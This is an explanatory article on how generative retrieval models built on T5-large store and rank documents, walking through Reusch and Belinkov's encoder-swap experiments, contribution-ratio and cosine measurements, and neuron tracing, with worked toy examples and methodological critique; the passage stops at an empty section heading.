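# Reverse-engineering the retrieval process in generative retrieval models

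## How a generative retrieval model stores and ranks documents

Information retrieval is the task of finding the documents in a collection that answer a query and ranking them by relevance. Most search systems do this with a prebuilt index. BM25, the standard keyword method, looks up the query's words in a table that lists the documents containing each word. A dense retriever converts every document into a vector ahead of time, converts each query when it arrives, and ranks the documents by how well their vectors match the query's. A cross-encoder takes the query and one document together as input and outputs a relevance score.

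A generative retrieval model does not use an external index. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, that takes a query as input and outputs an identifier, a number or string that stands for a relevant document. Everything the model can use about the collection is stored in its weights. *A Survey of Generative Information Retrieval* (Kuo, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) restricts the term to systems in which one model maps the query directly to identifiers, without first processing the query or later reranking the documents.

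This simplicity also makes the search hard to inspect. Reusch and Belinkov (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*, were to their knowledge the first to trace the computation from query to identifier, which they divide into three stages. The model performs ordinary transformer computations but is trained in an unusual way.

### The Differentiable Search Index

Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022) introduced the training scheme in *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*. They started from T5, a pretrained language model that turns one text into another, and trained it further on two tasks at once. In the indexing task, the model is given a document's text and trained to output that document's identifier. In the retrieval task, it is given a query and trained to output the identifier of a document that answers the query. Users of the finished model need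 only the retrieval task, but the indexing task ties each otherwise arbitrary identifier to its document's content.

Tay and colleagues tested how much retrieval accuracy depends on the indexing task, using Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs real Google queries with the Wikipedia articles that answer them. On a version with 100,000 query–document pairs, a model trained to map a document's text to its identifier ranked the right document first for 13.5% of queries. Training in both directions gave 13.2%. Accuracy was 0% when the model was trained only to map identifiers to text, when it was trained to fill in hidden random spans of text and identifier, and when it was trained without indexing.

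The data split probably contributes to that last zero. The dataset has 100,000 pairs but only 86,000 documents, so at least 72,000 documents occur in exactly one pair. If such a pair is in the validation set, a model without an indexing task was never trained on the document's identifier.

Later studies reuse two practical settings from this work. First, the model receives only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each document, because accuracy dropped substantially once the excerpt grew past 64 tokens. Second, training mixes about 32 indexing examples with every retrieval example, because teaching the two tasks one after the other gave mediocre results. The model therefore stores only an association between a document's opening passage, some queries and an identifier.

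### Atomic and multi-token identifiers

Tay and colleagues compared three kinds of identifier. An atomic identifier is a single new token in the model's vocabulary, one per document. A naive string identifier is an arbitrary integer that the model generates piece by piece. A semantic identifier is a sequence of digits based on the document's content. To create these, a clustering algorithm sorts the documents into ten groups by content, then sorts each group of more than 100 documents into ten again, repeating until no group is larger than that. The identifier lists the document's group at each level, followed by its number within the last group. For example, document 42 in subgroup 1 of group 3 gets the digits 3, 1, 4, 2. Documents on similar subjects therefore tend to share their first digits.

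With atomic identifiers, the model scores every document in a single step for each query, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. This needs one extra row of weights for each document. Neither type of string identifier needs these extra rows, but both take several steps to generate, with a beam search that keeps a handful of promising partial identifiers at each step.

On the full Natural Questions set, semantic identifiers did best. With them, the largest model, at 11 billion parameters, ranked the right document first for 40.4% of queries, compared with 24.3% for a dense retriever built on the same pretrained T5. Atomic identifiers gave erratic results of 20.7%, 11.6%, 28.1% and 24.0% for the four model sizes in ascending order. The second size, T5-large, which Reusch and Belinkov later analysed, did no better than BM25. Tay and colleagues reported that some of the atomic runs failed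 to converge and suspected the newly initialised output layer. The largest atomic model scored slightly higher, at 25.1%, when they trained it on the indexing task alone, without any queries. This is good evidence that indexing stores usable content in the weights, but also a sign that atomic training was unstable.

### One query through T5

T5 consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the query's N tokens into N vectors, e₁ to e_N, each of which reflects its own token and the neighbouring ones. For the query "who wrote the harry potter books", the vector at "potter" also contains some information about "harry". The decoder then produces the output, starting from a start token. T5 uses its padding token, a blank filler, as the start token, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

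The decoder therefore begins every search from the same vector, whatever the query. With an atomic identifier the first output token is the whole answer, so the decoder never has more than this one position to work on. Researchers describe its state as a residual stream: a running vector r that starts as the embedding of the start token and to which each component adds its output. T5-large has 24 decoder layers with three components apiece, self-attention, cross-attention and an MLP, in that order. The final state is a plain sum:

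r_final = r_start + the outputs of 24 × 3 = 72 components

Researchers can analyze the model by measuring, deleting or replacing any term in this sum.

**The MLP.** An MLP consists of neurons. Neuron i has an input vector pᵢ and an output vector oᵢ, both fixed after training, and the component computes

MLP(r) = Σᵢ aᵢ oᵢ, with aᵢ = ReLU(pᵢ · r)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron adds nothing when its input vector points away from the current state. When the two line up, the neuron adds a multiple of oᵢ. The query affects which neurons activate and how strongly, but each neuron's oᵢ is the same for every query.

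**Cross-attention.** This is the only component through which the query enters the decoder. Each cross-attention head has matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. It turns the decoder's state into a search vector q = W_Q r and each encoder vector into a key kⱼ = W_K eⱼ and a value vⱼ = W_V eⱼ. It then computes

sⱼ = q · kⱼ

(α₁, …, α_N) = softmax(s₁, …, s_N)

output of the head = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so the head returns a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on the query tokens whose keys best match q. The component joins the outputs of all its heads and multiplies the result by a matrix, W_O. The state r affects only the weights, and the content that the heads add to the stream comes from the encoder.

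**Self-attention** uses the same formulas as cross-attention, except that keys and values come from the decoder's own positions. In an atomic model there is only one position, so there is one score s, and its softmax is e^s / e^s = 1 for any s. W_Q and W_K therefore have no effect on the result. Each head returns W_V r, and after the final multiplication the whole component amounts to one fixed matrix applied to r. With multi-token identifiers, the decoder holds several positions from the second step on, and self-attention can select among them.

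These formulas, which follow Reusch and Belinkov, leave out one operation. In the T5 code that the company Hugging Face publishes, every component works on a normalised copy of the stream:

norm(r) = g × r / √(mean of the squared entries of r)

Here g is a learned factor for each entry, and the normalisation leaves the stream itself unchanged. Strictly, then, self-attention in an atomic model is linear in the normalised state. Omitting the normalisation matters little for the MLP, because g can be folded into the input vectors pᵢ, and dividing by a positive number changes how strongly a neuron responds but not whether it responds. The code also omits the rescaling of attention scores that Reusch and Belinkov include before the softmax.

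### From the final state to a ranking

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix has a row for each word token in T5's original vocabulary and a new row for each document. Each document's logit is the dot product of its row with the final state, much like the scoring step of a dense retriever. The model ranks documents by logit, with the highest at Rank 1.

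Reusch and Belinkov print the step as

logits = W_U · √d_model · ReLU(r_final)

where d_model is the number of entries in r. The code from Hugging Face does something else:

logits = W_U · norm(r_final) / √d_model

This step has no ReLU, and it divides by the square root where the printed formula multiplies by it. The change in the square root does not affect the ranking, because scaling all logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. A ReLU would matter, because it would set every negative entry of the final state to zero.

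A made-up model with four entries in its state and three documents shows the difference. Suppose the start token contributes (1, 1, 1, 0), cross-attention adds (2, −1, 1, 0), the MLPs add (1, −4, 0, 0), and self-attention adds nothing. The final state is the sum, (4, −4, 2, 0). Its squared entries have a mean of 9, so normalisation divides by 3 (taking g as 1). The last step divides by √4 = 2, so h = (2/3, −2/3, 1/3, 0). Document B's row is (0, −3, 3, 0), so its logit is 2 + 1 = 3.

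| Document | Row in W_U | Share from start token | Share from cross-attention | Share from MLPs | Logit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | (0, −3, 3, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | (0, 3, 0, 3) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 | 3 |

Because the final state is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from individual components. In this example, cross-attention favours A and B equally, and the MLPs put B ahead. A softmax over the three logits gives B a probability of about 0.73, A 0.27 and C less than 0.01. In a real model, word tokens also receive logits and take some of the probability.

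With the printed formula, the state would become (4, 0, 2, 0) and the logits would be 24, 12 and 0, so A would rank first. The ReLU sets the negative second entry to zero, which removes B's main support. Reusch and Belinkov trained their models with Hugging Face's library, so the ReLU is most likely an error in the paper and not something the models compute.

In the same toy model, training stores a document by raising the probability of its identifier. In plain gradient descent, one step on an example whose target is B adds to B's row a multiple of h proportional to 1 − 0.73, and subtracts from each other row a multiple of h proportional to that document's own probability. A's row moves noticeably away from h, and C's hardly moves. The step also changes weights further back in the model, so that B's opening text and the queries B answers both lead to final states near B's row. A document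 is therefore stored partly in its own row and partly in these other weights, but the formulas alone don't show which weights those are.

### The five models that Reusch and Belinkov trained

Reusch and Belinkov trained their own models because no earlier study had published any of this kind. They fine-tuned T5-large five times with atomic identifiers and took their hyperparameters from Tay and colleagues. For models with an indexing task, the input to that task was the first 32 tokens of each document. Three models use Natural Questions, and two use TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. In training one TriviaQA model, each document was represented by its text. The other, labeled QG for query generation, has no separate indexing task and was trained on documents represented by artificial queries that another group had generated.

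The scores below are Hits@10 on held-out queries, the share of queries for which a relevant document is among the first ten results.

| Model | Collection | What represents a document in training | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ10k | 10,000 documents from Natural Questions | its first 32 tokens | 63.9 |
| NQ100k | 100,000 documents from Natural Questions | its first 32 tokens | 50.2 |
| NQ320k | all of Natural Questions | its first 32 tokens | 48.0 |
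| Trivia-QA | TriviaQA | its first 32 tokens | 82.2 |
| Trivia-QA QG | TriviaQA | generated queries | 67.0 |

The 320k in NQ320k is the number of query-document pairs, and many queries share a document. Tay and colleagues counted 228,000 distinct documents in the set, and Reusch and Belinkov's project page lists 220,000 as the size of their largest collection. In Reusch and Belinkov's study, NQ10k and NQ100k are named for their number of documents. Tay and colleagues' set of 100,000 pairs, by contrast, contained 86,000 distinct documents.

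The five models perform respectably for their type. The atomic T5-large models of Tay and colleagues had reached 59.4, 52.3 and 37.6 on the three Natural Questions sets. The new models score close to that on the two smaller sets, though the test queries are not the same, and ten points higher on the full set. For about half the test queries on the two larger sets, however, no relevant document ranks in the top ten. Most of the experiments use only the correct queries, those for which the unmodified model already puts a relevant document at Rank 1. Reusch and Belinkov set the failures aside as a separate subject. Their account describes how these models succeed, and the process may well be different when they fail.

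### Identifiers and accuracy in late 2026

Only six of the 20 methods that Kuo and colleagues tabulated in 2024 used atomic (single-token) identifiers, and work from October 2026 has moved further from them. Allal, Randrianarivo and Lamprier (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Semantic ID Spaces for Generative Information Retrieval*, divide current identifiers into text, such as titles, web addresses or phrases from the document, and numerical codes. They name two dominant methods for producing codes that carry meaning, both of which start from a vector that a separate pretrained model computes for the document.

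Product quantisation cuts that vector into slices and replaces each slice with the number of the nearest entry in a small codebook. The codes are independent of one another. Residual quantisation encodes the whole vector as the number of the nearest codebook entry, subtracts that entry, encodes what remains with a second codebook, and repeats, so the codes run from coarse to fine. Both methods produce a short sequence as the identifier, and the decoder usually searches only among sequences that belong to real documents. *Disentangling Paradigm, Identifier, and Decoding in Generative Retrieval* (Randrianarivo, Renaud and Allal, 2026) uses 16 codes with 512 possible values each, which adds 8,192 tokens to the vocabulary however big the collection is, whereas an atomic model of Natural Questions needs more than 200,000.

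It is less clear how much the meaning in the codes helps. Randrianarivo and colleagues also trained models on random codes. On NQ320K, a decoder that writes one code after another put the right document first for 40.0% of queries with random codes, 45.4% with residual codes and 48.8% with product codes. They conclude that models on this benchmark largely memorise which identifier goes with which query. Random codes did far worse on MS300K, a benchmark of web pages, though those models had not finished learning when the training budget ran out. The NQ320K result is mildly reassuring for the atomic models, whose identifiers are also meaningless, because such identifiers evidently do not prevent retrieval on Natural Questions.

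How generative retrieval compares with dense retrieval depends on the collection. Randrianarivo and colleagues list published scores for the share of queries whose top result is correct. On NQ320K, a recent generative system called DDRO scores 48.9%, compared with 24.5% for the dense retriever ANCE and 14.1% for BM25. On MS300K, DDRO scores 32.9%, ANCE 29.7% and BM25 18.9%. The best model that Randrianarivo and colleagues trained themselves scores 24.9% on MS300K, below ANCE. They trained it only on real queries, with no indexing task, so the method can probably do better.

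The large margin on NQ320K should also be discounted, because for more than three quarters of its test queries, the right document had already been the answer to a training query. The models with product codes ranked the right document first for only about 2 to 3% of the remaining queries, and those with random codes never did. These collections are also small by web search standards. Reusch and Belinkov cite an extensive earlier comparison in which generative models did worse than traditional methods once the collection passed eight million documents. Scores reported for NQ320K do not always refer to the same collection, either. Allal and colleagues removed articles with duplicate titles and kept 109,739 documents, about half the number in the largest model that Reusch and Belinkov examined.

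## Replacing the encoder to find where the corpus is stored

Apart from a document's row in the unembedding matrix, the weights that store it could be in the encoder or the decoder. Reusch and Belinkov began their analysis by testing which one stores the documents.

Reusch's lecture slides, *Interpretability of Generative Information Retrieval*, illustrate two hypotheses with the query "harry potter", for which the right answer is document 21. In the first, the encoder identifies the document. Its output vectors contain some code for document 21, and the decoder only converts that code into the matching output token. In the second, the encoder's vectors represent only the meaning of the query, and the decoder works out which document goes with it.

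The hypotheses predict different results for a hybrid model. Suppose researchers train a second model on the same collection without document 21, then join its encoder to the first model's decoder. If the encoder has to supply a code for document 21, the hybrid should fail, because the new encoder's training never linked any text to that document. Reusch expects 0% accuracy in this case. If the encoder only has to represent the words "harry potter", the hybrid should do nearly as well as the original.

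### Encoders that lack ten documents

Reusch and Belinkov ran this test on NQ10k, their smallest collection. They trained four additional models, leaving a different set of ten validation documents out of each one's training. With their own decoders, these models performed about as well as the full model. Reusch and Belinkov then joined each new encoder to the full model's decoder and entered the queries for the ten documents that encoder had not been trained on.

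They measured the results in two ways. Hits@1 appears here as a count of documents at Rank 1. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over n queries, of one divided by the rank of the first relevant document:

MRR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1/rankᵢ

Ranks of 1, 2 and 4, for example, give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.58. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, assuming one query per document.

| Source of the encoder | Missing documents at Rank 1 | MRR | Possible ranks of the others |
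|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (nothing missing) | 10 of 10 | 1 | none |
| Model I | 8 of 10 | 0.867 | 3 and 3, or 2 and 6 |
| Model II | 7 of 10 | 0.754 | best of the three at 5 or better |
| Model III | 8 of 10 | 0.853 | 3 and 5, or 2 and one between 29 and 40 |
| Model IV | 8 of 10 | 0.820 | one between 5 and 10, the other at 10 or worse |

Altogether, the hybrids ranked the right document first in 31 of 40 cases. A random guess among 10,000 documents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so even a handful of successes in such a small sample would have refuted the strict form of the first hypothesis.

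It matters more for estimating how much the hybrids lost. If the 40 cases are independent, 31 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 62% to 88%. The documents are not a random sample, either. The full model ranks all ten first, but it ranks the correct document first for only about 40% of its test queries. At that rate, ten randomly chosen documents would all be ranked first about once in 10,000 draws. Reusch and Belinkov must therefore have chosen documents that the full model already retrieved, so a swap can only lower the score.

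Some of the loss may also come from joining two separately trained networks, which could cause errors even if both had trained on every document. Swapping in an encoder from a second training run on all 10,000 documents would measure this effect, but Reusch and Belinkov report no such control.

According to the slides, all four models trained on the "same 9990 documents", which would mean the same ten documents were tested four times. The paper instead refers to 4 × 10 removed documents and is probably right, since it is more specific.

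### An encoder with no retrieval training

The four encoders had still trained on the other 9,990 documents, so they could have learned something useful about the collection as a whole, such as which words in a query best distinguish one Wikipedia article from another. Reusch and Belinkov therefore replaced the full model's encoder with the one from the original pretrained T5-large, which had no retrieval training.

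This test used all of the queries the full model had answered correctly, so the average rank before the swap was 1. After the swap, the average was 21.66. The relevant document stayed at Rank 1 for most queries, and only a few documents fell below Rank 1,000. For comparison, a random ordering of 10,000 documents would give an average rank of about 5,000.

An average of 21.66 can mislead, because a few very bad ranks have a large effect on it. Here are two invented sets of 100 queries that both fit the published description:

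| | At Rank 1 | Somewhat worse | Very bad | Average rank | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 90 | 8 at Rank 5 | 2 at Rank 1,018 | 21.66 | 0.92 |
| Set B | 55 | 44 at Rank 25 | 1 at Rank 1,011 | 21.66 | 0.57 |

In Set A, two queries account for 2,036 of the 2,166 summed ranks. Without them, the average rank would be 1.33. These two failures barely affect MRR, since a document at Rank 1,018 and one at Rank 50 both add almost nothing to it.

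The average limits how many documents can have dropped very far in the ranking. Each document below Rank 1,000 adds at least 1,000 positions to the total, and the total exceeds a perfect score by only 20.66 positions per query, so at most about 2% of the documents can have dropped that far. But the average doesn't show whether the pretrained encoder preserved 90% of the correct answers or 55%, and Reusch and Belinkov give no exact share. That makes it hard to compare this result with the 31 out of 40 in the first experiment, or to estimate how much the encoder's retrieval training contributes.

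### What the two swaps rule out

Both experiments rule out the possibility that the encoder alone stores the documents, but it could still store some of the information. The fine-tuned encoder could contain a partial copy of what the decoder contains. Removing that copy would then do little harm on easy queries and more on difficult ones. The encoder could also have adapted to the collection in ways that improve the ranking without identifying individual documents. The failures in both experiments are compatible with either explanation, or with a mismatch between the two networks.

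Reusch and Belinkov state the conclusion with varying confidence. In the paper's discussion, they conclude that the documents are not stored exclusively in the encoder, while in the abstract they call the decoder the primary component responsible for retrieval. On their project page, they present it as a hypothesis that the encoder represents the query's meaning. In their slides, they state without qualification that the decoder identifies the document. The abstract's wording seems fair for the queries they tested on NQ10k, but the claim in the slides is stronger than the swaps alone can justify.

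The decoder was already known to store part of the corpus, because it includes the unembedding matrix, which has a row for each document. The reverse experiment, pairing the full model's encoder with a decoder that lacks ten documents, could not retrieve those documents because the decoder has no output tokens for them. A fairer version would first copy the ten missing rows from the full model. If retrieval still failed, the missing information would probably be in the decoder's layers, although retrieval could also fail because the copied rows don't match the other decoder's final states.

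The swaps show that the link between a document's subject and its identifier is stored mostly outside the encoder, but they do not show that all knowledge about the subject is stored outside it. T5's pretraining data, a large collection of web text, may well include some of these Wikipedia articles, so the original encoder could already associate Harry Potter with J. K. Rowling. It cannot contain the link between that subject and an arbitrary identifier, because the identifiers did not exist until the retrieval training.

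Other evidence supports this division of labour. Reusch and Belinkov found that the information passing from encoder to decoder resembles ordinary words far more than document identifiers. *Model Editing for New Document Integration in Generative Information Retrieval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an encoder places unseen documents near related ones even though the decoder fails to produce the unseen documents' identifiers.

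However, neither swap covers the larger collections. A decoder may have plenty of room for 10,000 documents but not for more than 200,000, and training might then store more of the information in the encoder.

### Why the encoders are interchangeable

Normally, an encoder from one model does not work with a decoder from another, even if both models learned the same task. The formulas for cross-attention show why. For any invertible matrix R, the key for encoder vector eⱼ is

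W_K eⱼ = (W_K R⁻¹)(R eⱼ)

If the encoder outputs R eⱼ and the decoder uses the matrix W_K R⁻¹, they therefore produce exactly the same keys as the original pair. The same holds for the values. The task doesn't favour any particular R, so two models that start from different random weights will generally learn different coordinates. If researchers join the encoder of one to the decoder of the other, the decoder computes W_K R eⱼ, which can be meaningless even when both encoders represent the query equally well.

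Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, used autoencoders to demonstrate the problem. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a vector and a decoder that reconstructs the image from it. They trained each model five times with different random seeds, then combined encoders and decoders from different runs, which produced wrong images. When the models instead described each image by its similarity to a shared set of reference examples, the combinations worked almost as well as the original pairs, with errors up to a hundred times smaller than before. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, attributes such failures to incompatible coordinate systems that can hide a similar structure.

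The encoders that Reusch and Belinkov exchanged avoid this problem because they all descend from the same pretrained T5-large. Their coordinates were identical before retrieval training, and the successful swaps suggest that they stayed close afterwards. This shared origin also narrows the experiment's conclusion. T5's encoder could already represent a question well enough before retrieval training, so it needed little change. A model trained from random weights would have to learn to encode questions from scratch, and it might divide the work between encoder and decoder differently. Reusch and Belinkov suspect that different pretraining could lead to different retrieval mechanisms.

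### Stronger tests

The simplest improvement would be to leave out more documents. If researchers left out 1,000 validation documents, the full model would answer about 400 of their queries correctly, and the margin of error on the hybrid's score would shrink to around four percentage points. Running the same test on NQ320k would show whether the encoder contributes more as the collection grows.

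Another option is to freeze the pretrained encoder from the start and train only the decoder. If the resulting model performed as well as the ordinary one, the encoder would not need to store anything specific to the collection. An ordinary model could still use its encoder for storage, though.

Using an encoder from a different pretraining run would test whether the result depends on T5's particular pretraining. A direct swap would probably fail simply because the coordinates would differ. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out that plugging one network's layers into another fails even when the two networks are identical except for the order of their neurons. They instead freeze both networks and train one simple layer between them, such as a single matrix applied to every token's vector, then measure how much worse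 the combined model performs than the original. With this method, image classifiers that started from different random weights could exchange layers with only a small loss of accuracy.

In a generative retrieval model, the layer added between encoder and decoder could itself store documents. T5-large uses vectors of 1,024 entries, so a full matrix has about a million weights, or roughly 100 for each document in NQ10k. Researchers would have to train the layer on queries for some documents and test it on queries for others. They would also need the control that Bansal and colleagues used, which replaces the new encoder with an untrained network with random weights, to check that the added layer is not mainly responsible for the results.

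Even a working combination would not prove that the new encoder represents queries in the same way as T5's. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully connected models that had learned different tasks from different kinds of data, and even connected clustered random noise to trained image classifiers. A later paper, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, attributes this weakness to the standard method ignoring which input changes each model disregards. Answering the storage question requires only evidence that an encoder never trained on a document can still supply what the decoder needs to find it. Testing on documents that the connecting layer has not trained on should also rule out the crudest false success, in which the layer memorises which input pattern goes with which answer.

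## Measuring what each decoder component adds and what activates it

The encoder swaps on NQ10k suggest that the decoder does most of the searching. To find out which of its 72 components are responsible, Reusch and Belinkov first recorded what each one does during ordinary retrieval, without changing the model. They measured how much each component adds to the residual stream and in which direction, then traced which earlier components activate it.

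### Length and direction

For each layer, Reusch and Belinkov took the residual stream before the layer (r_begin) and after it (r_end). They then calculated a contribution ratio for self-attention, cross-attention and the MLP:

ratio = ‖output of the component‖ / ‖r_end − r_begin‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Since a length has no direction, they also calculated the cosine of the angle between each output and the stream:

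cosine = (output · r_begin) / (‖output‖ × ‖r_begin‖)

A cosine of 1 means the output points in the same direction as the stream, 0 means it is at right angles to the stream, and −1 means it points in the opposite direction. They aggregated both measures over the correct queries in the validation set.

Suppose a stream with two entries enters a layer as (10, 0). Self-attention adds nothing, cross-attention adds (4, 3) and the MLP adds (−4, 0), so the layer's total change is (0, 3).

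| | Vector | Length | Ratio | Cosine with r_begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | (4, 3) | 5 | 1.67 | 0.8 |
| MLP | (−4, 0) | 4 | 1.33 | −1 |
| Whole layer | (0, 3) | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Both ratios exceed 1 because the two outputs partly cancel. The ratios are therefore not percentages of the layer's change.

The ratios also allow comparisons only between components in the same layer, because a layer that moves the stream by 0.1 and one that moves it by 100 can have identical ratios. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) divided by the length of the stream instead, which allows comparisons between layers. They found that in Llama 3.1 70B, a decoder-only language model, layers in the second half change the stream much less than those in the first, except for the last few.

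### The three stages

The ratios change across layers in a similar way in all five retrieval models. In the first layers, the MLPs contribute most, and self-attention and cross-attention contribute little. The contribution of cross-attention then rises while that of the MLPs declines. In the last layers, the MLPs contribute most again, but self-attention and cross-attention also make sizeable contributions. Reusch and Belinkov divided the decoder into three stages at these turning points.

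| Stage | Layers | Largest contribution | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | 0–6 | MLPs | preparing the stream for later components |
| Bridging | 7–17 | cross-attention | carrying query information from encoder to decoder |
| Interaction | 18–23 | MLPs | combining query information with document information |

The middle row is slightly simplified, because in some models cross-attention contributes more than in the previous stage but still not the most. The ratios show only which components write the longest vectors. The roles in the last column are based on the tracing described below and on experiments that remove or replace components. Zhang and colleagues later started from the same three stages to edit models with multi-token identifiers.

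### Negative cosines in the late layers

In every layer of the interaction stage except the last, the outputs of all three kinds of component have negative cosine similarity with the residual stream. On NQ10k, Reusch and Belinkov also found cosine similarities below −0.9 between these outputs and the output of the priming MLPs. They suspect that the later layers remove information that the priming MLPs wrote.

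The paper describes the first of these cosines inconsistently. According to the text, it compares each output with the stream at the start of the layer, but a figure caption refers to the layer's output. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the sign, because late outputs that all point almost directly away from the same early vector also point in roughly the same direction. The layer's total change therefore has a positive dot product with each of them, and a cosine that is negative at the end of the layer was even more negative at the start.

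When a late component's output has a cosine below −0.9 with the early MLP output, at least 0.9² = 81% of its squared length lies along the early output's direction. The early output seems to be much the same for every query on NQ10k, because the model works almost as well when researchers replace it with its average. The information that distinguishes documents must therefore come mostly from the rest of the late output, which makes up at most 19% of its squared length, or 44% of its length. The high ratios of the late MLPs largely measure the part that is similar across queries.

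Csordás and colleagues also interpret a cosine near zero as a component writing something new, a negative cosine as erasing, and a positive cosine as strengthening what is already there. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the same interpretation. Csordás and colleagues warn that when a component erases old content and writes new content at once, the cosine doesn't reveal the new content. This may well apply to the late MLPs of a retrieval model. Llama 3.1 70B shows nearly the reverse pattern, with mostly negative cosines in the first half of its layers and positive ones in the second, so late erasure is not a general property of transformers.

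The cosine does not measure how much a component removes, either. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, used a projection ratio for this:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

If an early component writes b = (10, 0), later outputs of (−0.1, 0) and (−10, 0) both have a cosine similarity of −1 with b. Their projection ratios are −0.01 and −1, so the first removes 1% of b and the second removes all of it.

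Janiak and colleagues also require evidence that the later component responds to the earlier one. In a four-layer language model, they found six attention heads in layer 2 that together cancelled about 91% of what one head in layer 0 had written. When they hid the early head's output from the later heads, 91% of it remained in the residual stream after layer 2's attention step, compared with 12% in an ordinary run. The later heads were therefore mostly reacting to what the early head wrote. Reusch and Belinkov report no such test, so their late components might add roughly the same negative vector whatever the early MLPs write.

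The negative cosines have another possible explanation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies language models in which one or two early blocks write extreme values into a few entries of the stream. These values persist through the middle layers until one or a few late blocks cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In between, they make the state at the affected tokens nearly constant, so it acts more like extra model parameters than like information about the input. If T5 did the same, its early MLPs would dominate and its late components would point against them, much as Reusch and Belinkov observed.

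The decoder of an atomic model may be especially prone to this because it has only a first position. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that the length of the stream at the first position spikes by a factor of 310 in Llama-3.1-8B. Such spikes can distort measures of similarity. Of the 16 models, only Gemma-3-12b had layers that appeared less alike than a theoretical reference value, and they no longer did once Gahtan and colleagues gave all tokens the same length.

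No one seems to have looked for these spikes in a generative retrieval model. In Sun and colleagues' models, the MLPs that create the spikes multiply two projections of the input, which the ReLU MLPs of T5-large do not do. The cancellation in those models also involves at most four blocks, rather than every component over several layers as in T5-large. Recomputing the T5 cosines without the few largest entries of each vector would help test whether spikes explain them. If the cosines then moved close to zero, the late layers would mainly be cancelling a few extreme values.

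### Tracing what activates a neuron

To find out how components affect one another, Reusch and Belinkov split the dot product p · r, which determines whether an MLP neuron is active, into one term for the start token and one for each earlier component:

p · r = p · r_start + Σ_c (p · c)

Here c runs over the outputs of all earlier components, and p · c is each output's contribution to the neuron's activation. A neuron in layer 18, for example, receives 56 contributions, three from each of the 18 layers before it and two from the attention components of its own layer. Normalisation does not change their proportions.

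Suppose a neuron in layer 20 has p = (1, 2) and the earlier outputs add up as follows. Groups that add nothing are left out.

| Source | Vector | Length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Priming MLPs | (6, −4) | 7.2 | −2 |
| Bridging cross-attention | (0, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| Interaction cross-attention | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | 2 |
| Interaction MLPs | (−4, 1) | 4.1 | −2 |
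| Whole stream | (4, 0.5) | 4.0 | 5 |

The neuron has an activation of 5. Without the bridging stage's cross-attention, the neuron's input would be −1, and it would switch off. The priming MLPs have the longest output of all, but that output lowers this neuron's input.

Reusch and Belinkov averaged the contributions over all active neurons and all correct queries, then grouped the sources by stage and type. They report the results as proportions but do not explain how they handled negative contributions. In this example, bridging cross-attention accounts for 6/5 = 120% of the neuron's input, or 6/9 = 67% if only positive contributions count.

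### Tracing where cross-attention looks

A cross-attention head is always active, so Reusch and Belinkov traced what directs it to the query token it attends to most. If k is that token's key, an earlier component's output c contributes (W_Q c) · k to the token's attention score.

An output that is the same for every query can therefore direct a search whose result depends on the query. For example, if a head's search vector matches the keys of nouns that name the subject, the early MLPs could set that vector the same way for every query. The head would still attend to "potter" in one query and "football" in another, because the keys come from the encoder.

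### The chain of activation in NQ10k

On NQ10k, the priming MLPs contribute the most to what cross-attention attends to during the bridging stage. Later, components from the bridging and interaction stages also contribute, though generally less than the priming MLPs. The exception is layer 22, where the interaction MLPs contribute the most. Reusch and Belinkov do not explain why.

The MLPs in the interaction stage are activated mostly by cross-attention, at first from the bridging stage and later also from the interaction stage. The last layer's MLP does not draw on cross-attention from its own layer. Together, the results indicate that early MLPs direct cross-attention to parts of the query, cross-attention writes information from those parts into the residual stream, and that information activates the late MLPs.

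Reusch and Belinkov repeated the analysis for individual cross-attention heads. The same 66% of heads ranked among the top five contributors for every correct query, and every head outside the last layer ranked in the top five for at least one query. Reusch and Belinkov conclude that all heads help compute the output.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. T5-large has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, so 66% of them is about 250 heads, far too many for a single top five. Each query must therefore have produced many rankings, presumably one per active neuron. With 4,096 neurons in each MLP, the interaction stage has 24,576 neurons, and a head might qualify by ranking in the top five for just one of them. Heads in the last layer also had fewer chances to qualify than the others, because only one MLP comes after them.

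### How reliable the measurements are

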